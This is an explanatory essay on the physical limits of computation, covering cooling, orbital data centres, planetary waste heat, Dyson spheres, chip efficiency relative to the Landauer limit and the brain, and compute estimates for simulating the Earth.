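If a ball of hardware gives off a fixed amount of heat per cubic metre, doubling its radius doubles the heat through each square metre of its surface. For a ball that cools only by radiation and can withstand 1,000 kelvins, Sandberg gives a maximum radius of 170 kilometres divided by p, the heat output in watts per cubic metre. At a kilowatt per cubic metre, that is 170 metres. He also calculates that a molecular computer holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre and erasing each one 10^15 times a second would give off 2.8 megawatts per cubic centimetre even at the Landauer limit, and would vaporise.

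Spreading the parts out solves the heat problem but lengthens the delays. Suppose each of the billion one-millimetre parts in the earlier example of signal delay gives off a milliwatt, for a total of one megawatt:

| | Ball | Flat disc |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 62 cm | 18 m |
| Heat through each square metre | 207 kW | 0.5 kW |
| Temperature if cooled only by radiation | 1,380 K | 306 K |
| Delay from centre to edge, at 3 gigahertz | 6.2 cycles | 178 cycles |

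The ball would get hot enough to destroy any ordinary chip. The disc would be only slightly above room temperature, but its signals would take 29 times as long to reach the edge.

### Carrying heat away with water

A computer can stay compact if a fluid flows through it, because heat leaves through many internal channels as well as the outer surface. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* cites an Nvidia reference design in which a 100-megawatt data centre holds about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the site's other equipment. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would account for about 180 kilowatts. If the rack could shed that heat only by radiating it from its outer surface of roughly 9 square metres, the surface would reach about 770 kelvins.

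The coolant flow needed, in kilograms per second, is

power / (heat capacity × temperature rise),

a formula that Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, applies to spacecraft. A kilogram of water that warms by 10 degrees absorbs about 42 kilojoules, so the rack needs 4.3 litres of water per second. Cooling it with air that warms by the same amount would take about 15 cubic metres per second, some 3,500 times the volume.

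Keeping the chips cooler requires a faster flow of water. Halving the water's temperature rise requires twice the flow. In turbulent pipes, the pressure needed grows roughly as the square of the flow, so the pumps use about eight times as much power.

The water only moves the heat, which must then pass to the air, a river or the sea. A one-gigawatt site would need to circulate about 24 cubic metres of water per second if the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. This is the flow of a small river, but power stations already handle as much.

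### Radiators in space

A spacecraft has no air or water around it, so its heat has to leave as radiation. A perfectly black surface at temperature T emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 kelvins this is about 460 watts per square metre. A one-gigawatt computer in space would need about 2.2 square kilometres of one-sided radiator at that temperature, or half that area if both sides of the panel face empty space.

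Hotter radiators can be much smaller. Raising the temperature by 10%, from 350 to 385 kelvins, cuts the area by nearly a third. But heat flows only from hotter to colder, so the chips have to be hotter than the radiator. 350 kelvins is already 77 °C, and the chip must be a few degrees hotter still for each stage between it and the radiator.

Real radiators emit less than ideal ones, and near the Earth they also absorb sunlight and heat from the planet. A radiator that absorbs 20% as much as it emits needs 25% more area, and one that absorbs 40% as much needs 67% more. Including such losses, Turyshev calculates that a satellite needs about 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt of computing. The same satellite needs about 5,600 square metres of solar panels, so the radiators are not its largest part.

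### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to build such machines. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which the company calls Starmind. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes SpaceX's rivals. Blue Origin applied in March 2026 to launch up to 51,600 satellites, and Google launched a test satellite in October for Suncatcher, a project to put its AI chips in orbit. The start-up Starcloud plans to use Nvidia GPUs.

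Starmind is still mostly a plan. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, expects launches to begin in the third quarter of 2027, but the licence requires only one working satellite by November 2033, with the full million due by November 2040. At an average of 175 kilowatts each, a million satellites would supply 175 gigawatts for computing, about three times what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

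According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across, with solar panels producing up to 250 kilowatts and 110 square metres of double-sided radiators. The radiators would stay edge-on to the Sun so they absorb little sunlight.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, the radiators would run at about 80 °C under the average load and 113 °C at the peak. This assumes that 110 square metres is the area of one side, that both sides emit 90% as much radiation as a black surface, and that they absorb none. The average temperature is hot but plausible. At the peak, SpaceX would probably have to keep the bursts short or use a heat pump. If the 110 square metres includes both sides, the radiators would have to run at about 147 °C even under the average load, which is too hot for ordinary processors.

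A solar-powered computer in space needs no separate radiator if it is spread evenly over its own panels. A flat black panel facing the Sun near the Earth's orbit absorbs about 1,360 watts per square metre. If it radiates from both sides, it settles at about 331 kelvins, or 58 °C, even if some of the energy runs a computer on the panel before turning into heat. The limits on radiating heat are real, but they don't rule out SpaceX's plan for a million satellites. Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites* reports that the astrophysicist Adam Becker pointed to these "basic physical limits" when he told AP that the project is "not going to happen".

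*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite of this kind, made of thousands of panels in a long line. If its solar cells were 20% efficient, the panels would cover about 59,000 square metres, the area of eight football pitches. Cooling would need no moving parts, but signals between chips would travel much further than in a data centre on the ground.

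Heat also has to get from the chip to the radiator. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that a processor can overheat in one spot while the spacecraft's average temperature is safe. The survey suggests that software should predict temperatures, including the effects of passing in and out of the Earth's shadow, and move or postpone work accordingly.

Small meteoroids and debris can also puncture radiators, and the expected number of punctures grows with the radiator's area. Engineers can divide a radiator into sections that close off separately, but the extra pipes and valves add weight. Turyshev allows 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre for a complete radiator. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes a 6-square-metre radiator for a 2-kilowatt computer that would weigh about 5 kilograms, or roughly 0.8 kilograms per square metre. That is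 less than half of Turyshev's lowest figure, so it seems optimistic.

Cost is a stronger objection to orbital data centres than heat. Turyshev estimates that one would weigh around 40 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and that infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that, building and launching the satellites could cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a Starmind satellite would weigh 7 tonnes, and launching a million of them at that price would cost about $24 trillion.

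Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society also asked the FCC to reject the application. The L.A. Times article *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists collisions and failures to dispose of old satellites among the concerns. The FCC did not judge whether the project could make money, which it said was outside its responsibilities.

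### Power on the ground

The case for putting data centres in orbit rests largely on the difficulty of getting more power on Earth. According to International Energy Agency figures reported by Live Trading News, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. The agency expects this to nearly double by 2030. The largest sites use around one gigawatt each.

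Data centres in the United States used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and Turyshev cites projections of 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. Meeting that demand would require adding 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average supply every year. He argues that the main constraint is often the time it takes to connect a site, build transmission lines, obtain equipment and secure a supply that works at peak demand, rather than the total energy available.

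Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, reports that a data centre takes about two years to build, while two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia took 15 years and cost $36.8 billion. Local opposition is also growing, and on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centres. These obstacles slow the growth of computing, but none is a hard limit.

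Physical limits on the power supply are much higher:

| Source or use | Power in watts | Compared with all data centres in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single data centres | 10^9 | 1/55 |
| All data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10^10 | 1 |
| All human energy use, 2022 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 370 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 2.2 million |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^15 |

The figure for absorbed sunlight is calculated from the 1,360 watts per square metre that arrive from the Sun. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, this is 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects about 30% of that and absorbs the other 238 watts per square metre over a surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. Solar panels could never convert all of this to electricity, and covering the planet with them would leave no light for plants.

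Nuclear fusion could in principle supply more power than sunlight does, but the Earth would then have to get rid of the extra heat.

### How waste heat warms the Earth

Like a satellite, the Earth can lose large amounts of heat only by radiation. Because radiation grows as the fourth power of temperature, 1% more heat raises the temperature by about 0.25%. The Earth radiates to space as if it were at about 255 kelvins, so extra heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would warm it by about 0.6 kelvins. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies the same reasoning to the surface, at 288 kelvins, which gives 0.7 kelvins.

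Both figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. The added heat would be about 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 watts that Balbi and Lingam cite for the effect of human greenhouse gases, so it would seriously change the climate.

Energy use is still far below that level. Human waste heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the whole planet. Reaching 1% of absorbed sunlight would take about 60 times present human energy use, or 22,000 times the power used by data centres in 2025. However, waste heat already warms some large cities noticeably because they produce so much of it in a small area.

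Balbi and Lingam consider what would happen if energy use kept growing. They cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 kelvins could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. By their formula, that much warming would take waste heat equal to 8.6% of absorbed sunlight, or about 500 times present energy use. Warming of about 42 kelvins could start a gradual loss of the planet's water. They find that even growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of starting.

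The calculation shows that energy use on a planet can't grow exponentially for long. It doesn't predict that people will let growth continue that far, and Balbi and Lingam discuss slower growth and expansion into space as alternatives. Their model is also simple. It gives a warming of 0.36 kelvins for the heat that industrial regions might release in 2100, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54.

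Solar power adds less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes only from light that would otherwise have gone back to space. If black panels replaced surroundings that reflect 30% of the light, the extra heat would be 30% of the energy the panels absorb.

Solar panels with 20% efficiency need five watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity. At 0.3 watts of added heat per watt of sunlight, they add about 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity, or less over dark ground. A nuclear plant adds about three watts, including the heat released when someone uses the electricity.

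Moving computers into orbit would avoid nearly all of this warming, because their heat would go into space. Solar satellites that beamed power down to computers on Earth would not have this advantage.

### Computers around a star

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture the star's entire output. Wright (2023) examines how well such a "Dyson sphere" could compute in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the Earth's mass. A solid shell would also be unstable, so a real Dyson sphere would probably be a swarm of satellites.

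Satellites in a swarm shade one another. If their total area equalled that of the sphere and their orbits were random, they would catch only 63% of the light. With twice the area, they would catch 86%.

A Dyson sphere has to radiate away all the energy it receives, or it would heat up until it came apart. Its temperature therefore depends on its size. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete shell that radiated only outwards would be at 394 kelvins, or 121 °C. To cool it to 300 kelvins, its builders would have to make it about 1.7 times as wide. A larger, colder shell can erase more bits per joule, but signals take longer to cross it:

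| Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | Temperature | Time for light to cross | Most bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394 K | 17 minutes | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| 10 | 125 K | 2.8 hours | 4.2 × 10^47 |
| 100 | 39 K | 28 hours | 1.3 × 10^48 |

The last column follows Wright's formula, which assumes ideal engines and erasure at the Landauer limit. The formula includes a factor of 4/3 because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into a large body at the same temperature.

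Making the shell a hundred times wider takes 10,000 times as much material but increases the computing speed only about tenfold. Sandberg calculated an ideal temperature of about 6 kelvins for a shell that radiates into the cosmic background. Such a shell would have a radius of 629 light-hours, so a signal would take 52 days to cross it. He considered this far too large to be practical and suggested that a smaller shell could beam its energy to computers elsewhere.

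A civilisation with too little material to surround its star would do best to place that material as close to the star as the hardware can survive. Wright finds that the stronger light there more than makes up for the lower efficiency of hotter machines.

The computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed nesting several shells inside one another, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He called this a "Matrioshka brain", after the Russian dolls. Wright shows that at the Landauer limit the inner shells add nothing. If the star is at temperature T_s, the inner shell at T_1 and the outer one at T_2, their computing speeds are proportional to

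(1/T_1 − 1/T_s) + (1/T_2 − 1/T_1) = 1/T_2 − 1/T_s.

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the outer shell could have done all the work alone. With less efficient engines, adding an inner shell lowers the total.

Nested shells could still help computers that, like present chips, use a fixed amount of energy per operation, far above the Landauer limit. Each shell can use nearly all of the star's output before passing it on as heat. In Wright's example, five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvins do about 3.6 times as much work as a single shell could. But the colder shells have to be very large. By Wright's formula, the 10-kelvin shell would have a radius about 1,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and light would take more than two weeks to cross it.

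## How far present chips are from the energy limit

Present chips use millions of times more energy per calculation than the Landauer limit. If they came close to that limit, a data centre could do millions of times more calculations with the same power supply and cooling.

### From erased bits to FLOP per joule

Forethought converts the Landauer limit into a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J by assuming that a FLOP erases about ten bits. This assumption is based on 8-bit arithmetic, where a FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so loses 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a little more, and Forethought rounds the total to ten.

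The true number may be lower because a chip often keeps its inputs in memory for later use, and the operation then loses less information.

Forethought compared this ceiling with about 10^13 FLOP/J for the chips of early 2025. The specifications Nvidia gives for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs allow a more recent comparison. The last column assumes that the number of erased bits grows in proportion to the length of the numbers:

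| Type of arithmetic | Top speed, FLOP per second | FLOP/J | Distance from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 7.0 OOMs |
| 8-bit, training | 7 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^12 | 6.6 OOMs |
| 4-bit, training | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 6.6 OOMs |
| 4-bit, running a trained model | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^13 | 6.5 OOMs |

The gap is still about 6.5 orders of magnitude. These figures are the chips' top speed divided by the power of the whole site, including cooling. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for the chip alone, and using that power instead would raise the calculated efficiency by 10% to 40%.

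### Why some people say three orders of magnitude

Some writers estimate that chips are only about three orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit. They usually count the energy to switch one bit, while Forethought counts the energy per FLOP, and a FLOP on an ordinary chip switches thousands of bits.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give the numbers needed to connect the two figures. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 gigahertz and does 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. That works out at 148,000 transistors for every FLOP it completes in a clock cycle. Typically about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in any one cycle. The rest is arithmetic:

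| Step | Value for the H100 |
|---|---|
| Energy per 16-bit FLOP (700 watts divided by the speed) | 7.1 × 10^-13 J |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 14,800 |
| Energy per switch | 4.8 × 10^-17 J |
| Energy per switch compared with the Landauer limit | 17,000 times, or 4.2 OOMs |
| Switches compared with the 20 bits a 16-bit FLOP might have to erase | 740 times, or 2.9 OOMs |
| Energy per FLOP compared with the Landauer limit | 12 million times, or 7.1 OOMs |

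The energy per switch is therefore 4.2 orders of magnitude above the limit of kT ln 2. A transistor that held a bit with only that much energy would flip at random, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more. The H100 uses 2.2 to 3.2 orders of magnitude more energy per switch than this estimate requires.

The calculation attributes all of the chip's energy to its transistors, including the energy used by wires and memory, so the true figure per switch is lower. But both common figures are roughly right. Engineers could close part of the larger gap by designing circuits that need fewer switches, without improving the transistor.

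A simple multiplier shows how many switches could in principle be avoided. Multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers takes 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, or about 300 transistors in a compact design. The count grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic. That would still be about ten times as many per operation as the multiplier needs. The others control the work, hold data or make the chip faster and more reliable.

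### Where the energy goes

Moving data takes much more energy than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for chips of the early 2020s, given here in femtojoules (fJ), or 10^-15 joules:

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ |
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |
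| Reading one bit from the main memory | about 5,000 fJ |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80,000 fJ, as much energy as the arithmetic for 530 FLOP. A chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times before fetching the next. Even at top speed, the H100 uses about 700 fJ for each 16-bit FLOP, so arithmetic accounts for only around a fifth of the total. The split is rough because the figures come from different sources.

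Wires account for a larger share of a chip's switching energy with each generation. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a millimetre of wire holds about as much charge as it did 15 years ago, and chips now contain kilometres of it. By 2004, wires accounted for about half of the switching energy in one processor. Ho and colleagues think wires have probably come to account for most of the switching energy since then.

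Leakage through switched-off transistors once looked like an equally serious problem. Eighty billion older transistors would have leaked about 520 watts, nearly the H100's whole power budget. In the 2010s, chip makers adopted transistors with a raised fin, which the controlling electrode surrounds on three sides. Eighty billion of these could leak as little as a hundredth of a watt.

Memory is the harder problem. According to the magazine Asterisk, the top speed of computing hardware grew 90,000-fold over 20 years, while main memory bandwidth grew only 30-fold. AI chips now use stacks of faster, more expensive memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin's memory can deliver 22 terabytes per second, or 44 trillion 4-bit numbers. To reach its top training speed of 35 petaflops, the chip must do about 800 operations for every number it reads. At 5,000 fJ per bit, reading at full speed would take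 around 880 watts, or 40% to 50% of the chip's power, though newer memory probably uses less energy per bit.

### How much better present transistors can get

Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient chips could become without a change of technology. Their estimate covers CMOS, the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all present processors, and excludes reversible logic, optical connections, and chips that calculate inside their memory. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires. The wires take

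capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

per FLOP. Nobody knows the best achievable value of any of these quantities, so the model gives each one a range:

| Quantity, for 4-bit arithmetic | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F |
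| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

In the middle of these ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP. A simulation that drew many random combinations from the ranges gave a central result of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J for 4-bit arithmetic. Converted to 16 bits, that is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. Forethought's factor of 200 comes from this figure.

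The energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce that energy by a factor of 49. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would use up most of the savings.

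The estimate that chips could become 207 times more energy-efficient than the H100 is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled roughly every 2.7 years since about 2010. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

Rubin achieves only a small part of the efficiency gain that the model allows. Based on the chip's own power of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 130 to 170 in 16-bit arithmetic and 240 to 310 in 4-bit training. The 4-bit figure is higher because Ho and colleagues assumed that 4-bit arithmetic would be 16 times as efficient as 16-bit, while on Rubin it is only about nine times as efficient.

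Even a perfect CMOS chip would be about 10,000 times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows. Its transistors need extra energy to be reliable, its circuits switch more bits than the calculation has to erase, and charging its wires takes energy too. Getting closer to the limit would take a different kind of device.

### How the brain compares

Forethought estimates that a human lifetime's learning takes 10^24 FLOP. Spread over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^15 FLOP per second. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it would do about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, two to four times what Nvidia lists for a Rubin data centre at 4-bit precision. Four bits is a reasonable basis for comparison because, as Ho and colleagues note, it matches existing estimates of the precision of the brain's operations. Real programs rarely reach a chip's top speed, so the brain's advantage is larger in practice.

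Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, however, and estimates of the FLOP per second needed to match a brain differ by several orders of magnitude. The brain would be far less efficient than Rubin at 10^13 FLOP per second and hundreds of times more efficient at 10^17.

Jacob Cannell has argued in a series of essays on the forum LessWrong that the brain is close to the physical limits for an ordinary computer. He uses this point against the idea, discussed in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. If evolution has already found most of the possible efficiency, an AI couldn't gain much by redesigning itself to use its energy better.

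Cannell's first point is that a reliable bit takes many times kT ln 2. His second is that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, does in one imprecise step what a digital circuit does with thousands of switches. His most disputed argument models a wire as a row of steps, each about a nanometre long, and each step uses roughly as much energy to pass a bit on as erasing one would take. At 10^15 operations per second, the brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation. In Cannell's model, that is only enough to carry a bit about 7 millimetres, so the brain could save little energy.

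A LessWrong writer called DaemonicSigil replied that the brain is not close to the thermodynamic limits. The wire model is the weakest part of Cannell's case. Moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase it, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for each nanometre. Wires lose energy because circuits charge and discharge them, and the loss falls if the voltage is lower or changes more gradually. Light can carry a bit through kilometres of glass without the signal being renewed at each step. But Asterisk points out that the channels that guide light can't be much narrower than its wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres, so they couldn't replace the brain's finest connections.

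The reply seems right about the hard limit, which on Forethought's assumptions is 600,000 times the brain's efficiency. Cannell's claim is more plausible as an effective limit for machines that lose energy in their wires, as present chips do. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate for that kind of machine is still about 90 times the brain's efficiency. The brain would roughly match that estimate if it did the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP per second, so the dispute over effective limits depends as much on what neurons compute as on the physics of wires.

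### Is hardware progress nearly over?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that progress in hardware was almost exhausted. He wrote that GPUs had stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018 and had since gained only from one-time features: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, faster memory, then 8-bit and finally 4-bit arithmetic. He concluded from his own research on number formats that any further step would save memory only by losing speed, or gain speed only by using more memory.

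The underlying problem is moving data. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient, but the data still have to travel. Processors, for example, have several levels of fast memory built with the same technology, and the larger levels are slower because they are further from the circuits that calculate. Dettmers concludes that it is easy to build a chip with an enormous top speed but hard to supply it with data. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Because costs now rise exponentially for linear gains, he expected the scaling of AI models to continue for one or two more years.

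Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later that AI developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimated that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' top speed, and that running a trained model often uses less than 10%. He expected better software and 4-bit training to recover much of this. He also argued that the models of late 2025 didn't show what the hardware of the time could do, because developers had trained them on older chips.

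Rubin, which Nvidia launched in January 2026, partly supports Dettmers. It does 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as the H100 of 2022, but has 4.2 times as many transistors and uses around three times the power. Its 16-bit efficiency is only 1.2 to 1.6 times the H100's, whereas the earlier trend would have given 2.8 times over those four years. Google's TPU 8t also shows the kind of trade-off he described. Tom's Hardware reports that its memory delivers 11.5% less data per second than its predecessor's, apparently because Google chose slower memory to reduce cost.

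At low precision, Dettmers was too pessimistic. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin runs trained models five times as fast as Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, with the same 4-bit format. Rubin also uses more power, so the gain per joule is smaller. ServeTheHome puts the TPU 8t at about twice the performance per watt of its predecessor, and notes that some of the work still needs more than four bits. Nvidia claims a much larger gain, saying that a machine with eight Rubin GPUs produces ten times as much text per megawatt as the Blackwell equivalent when both run the model Kimi K2 Thinking. Nvidia's comparison covers only one model, and the gain probably reflects better memory and software as well as better arithmetic.

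Lowering precision further may bring little more gain in efficiency. If the energy for arithmetic grows with the square of the number of bits, 4-bit operations can be at most 16 times as efficient as 16-bit ones. Rubin's top speed is already 12.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 16 bits.

Forecasts based on memory speed have been wrong before. In 2023, Asterisk described a scenario in which slow memory held back training and delayed GPT-5 until 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, although the name doesn't show how much computing power was used to train it.

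Fu's description of waste has held up well. The rewrite of the test program for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is an extreme example, but it involved one program on a chip whose software nobody had yet tuned. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the chip analysis firm, similarly argues that designing models, software and chips together can multiply several twofold gains into a hundredfold one.

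Some of the waste comes from the memory bottleneck that worries Dettmers, because a chip can't run at top speed while it waits for data. Asterisk reported that the best anyone had achieved with Nvidia's A100, a chip two generations before Blackwell, was about 60% of its top speed. Fu's figure of 20% suggests that this share has fallen as calculation has outpaced memory, though the models also differ. Better software can reduce the number of trips to memory, but each remaining trip still takes time and energy.

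The progress Fu describes, from using chips more fully, is also limited. A training run that uses 20% of its chips' top speed can gain at most a factor of five. Combined with the estimate of about 200 for CMOS, that would allow roughly 1,000 times as much useful arithmetic per joule as today, without a new kind of device. Dettmers's evidence suggests that this improvement will be slow and expensive, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible. Developers can also build more chips, or write software that needs fewer operations for the same result.

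## Simulated worlds and simulations inside simulations

Simulating the Earth and its people for one second would take about 10^24 operations if the simulation covered only what happens in people's brains, and more than 10^82 if it covered the physics of the whole planet. This choice also determines how many simulations could fit inside one another.

### Counting brains

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers a "posthuman" civilisation, which has most of the technology that physics allows. It might run "ancestor-simulations", which are detailed simulations of the people who lived before it. Bostrom argues that at least one of these statements is true:

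- Almost no civilisations at the human level ever become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like those of people today lives in a simulation.

The argument assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. It also requires ancestor-simulations to be cheap for a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom estimates the cost of simulating all of human history as

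100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second.

The lowest figure for the brain comes from scaling up the computation engineers needed to reproduce the function of a piece of the retina. The highest comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. Bostrom gives the product as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but his factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37. The error doesn't affect his argument, because even 1.5 × 10^37 operations would take only 15 millionths of a second on a computer with the mass of a large planet, for which he cites an estimate of 10^42 operations per second.

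By the same method, simulating one second in the lives of today's eight billion people would take between 8 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^26 operations. Simulating one 50-year life would take at least 1.5 × 10^23. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip could perform that minimum number of operations in about four months at its top speed, although nobody knows how to write the simulation program.

The figure of 10^42 may be too high for a compact machine. If a solid computer the size of Jupiter erased one bit per operation, its surface would have to be at about 1,400 kelvins to radiate the heat, even at the Landauer limit. To run cooler, it would have to avoid most erasures or spread its material over a larger area. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a fast machine, because a computer a billion times slower could still simulate all of human history in about four hours.

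Bostrom expects that simulating people's surroundings would take little computation. A person's senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, which is negligible next to the activity of the brain. The simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looks. They could read every simulated brain, so they would know when a person was about to use a microscope. If someone noticed a mistake, they could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and try again.

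Bostrom makes an exception for devices that turn unobserved microscopic events into results people can check. The main example is a computer, which the simulators might have to represent down to its individual logic elements. Bostrom thought they would have enough computing power for this, but noted that simulating machines might one day take more computing than simulating brains. Nvidia's H100 chip switches about 1.5 × 10^19 transistors per second, which equals the operations of 1,500 brains at 10^16 per second each. Simulating about 5.5 million such chips switch by switch would take as much computing as simulating everyone on Earth. The simulators could avoid most of this computing by reproducing what each program does and ignoring the transistors.

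### Counting physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza starts from the physical world instead. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, uses the Bekenstein bound to estimate how much information a simulation must hold. He then calculates the energy needed to encode it at the Landauer limit, assuming a computer as cold as the cosmic background:

| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to encode it |
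|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 8.9 × 10^101 J |
| The Earth at full resolution | 1.6 × 10^-35 m | 9.8 × 10^74 bits | 2.6 × 10^52 J |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10^-23 m | 1.65 × 10^51 bits | 4.3 × 10^28 J |

Vazza estimates that the visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10^71 joules, too little to simulate another like it. Encoding the Earth at full resolution would take as much energy as a globular cluster, a dense group of several hundred thousand stars, would release if all its stars turned entirely into energy.

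The low-resolution case uses the smallest scale that experiments have probed throughout the planet. Neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter, arrive from distant galaxies and pass through the Earth. Detectors have recorded one with an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10^-23 metres. Vazza concludes that a simulation has to be at least this detailed everywhere, even deep inside the Earth, where studies of earthquake waves resolve only about 100 kilometres. This requires 1.65 × 10^51 bits, roughly a dozen for every atom in the planet. Encoding them would take as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might be able to supply.

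The low-resolution simulation would still be extremely slow. Light crosses the smallest detail in 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds, so a simulated second takes about 2.4 × 10^31 steps. Vazza assigns the work to the smallest black hole that could store the data, with a radius of about a nanometre. Depending on its working temperature, the black hole could do between 8 × 10^15 and 5.6 × 10^17 operations per second on each bit.

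One simulated second would then take between 4.2 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 seconds, or about 1.3 million to 95 million years. The preprint incorrectly converts the shorter time to 1.4 × 10^7 years. Applying Lloyd's speed limit directly to a black hole of that mass gives 2.7 million years.

Vazza's low-resolution Earth takes about 4 × 10^82 operations per simulated second, at least 55 orders of magnitude more than counting brains.

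### Problems with the physics estimate

The Bekenstein bound is the maximum information a region could hold, but Vazza treats it as the minimum a simulation of that region must store. A terabyte disk can hold eight trillion bits, but if it contains only zeros, one sentence describes it completely.

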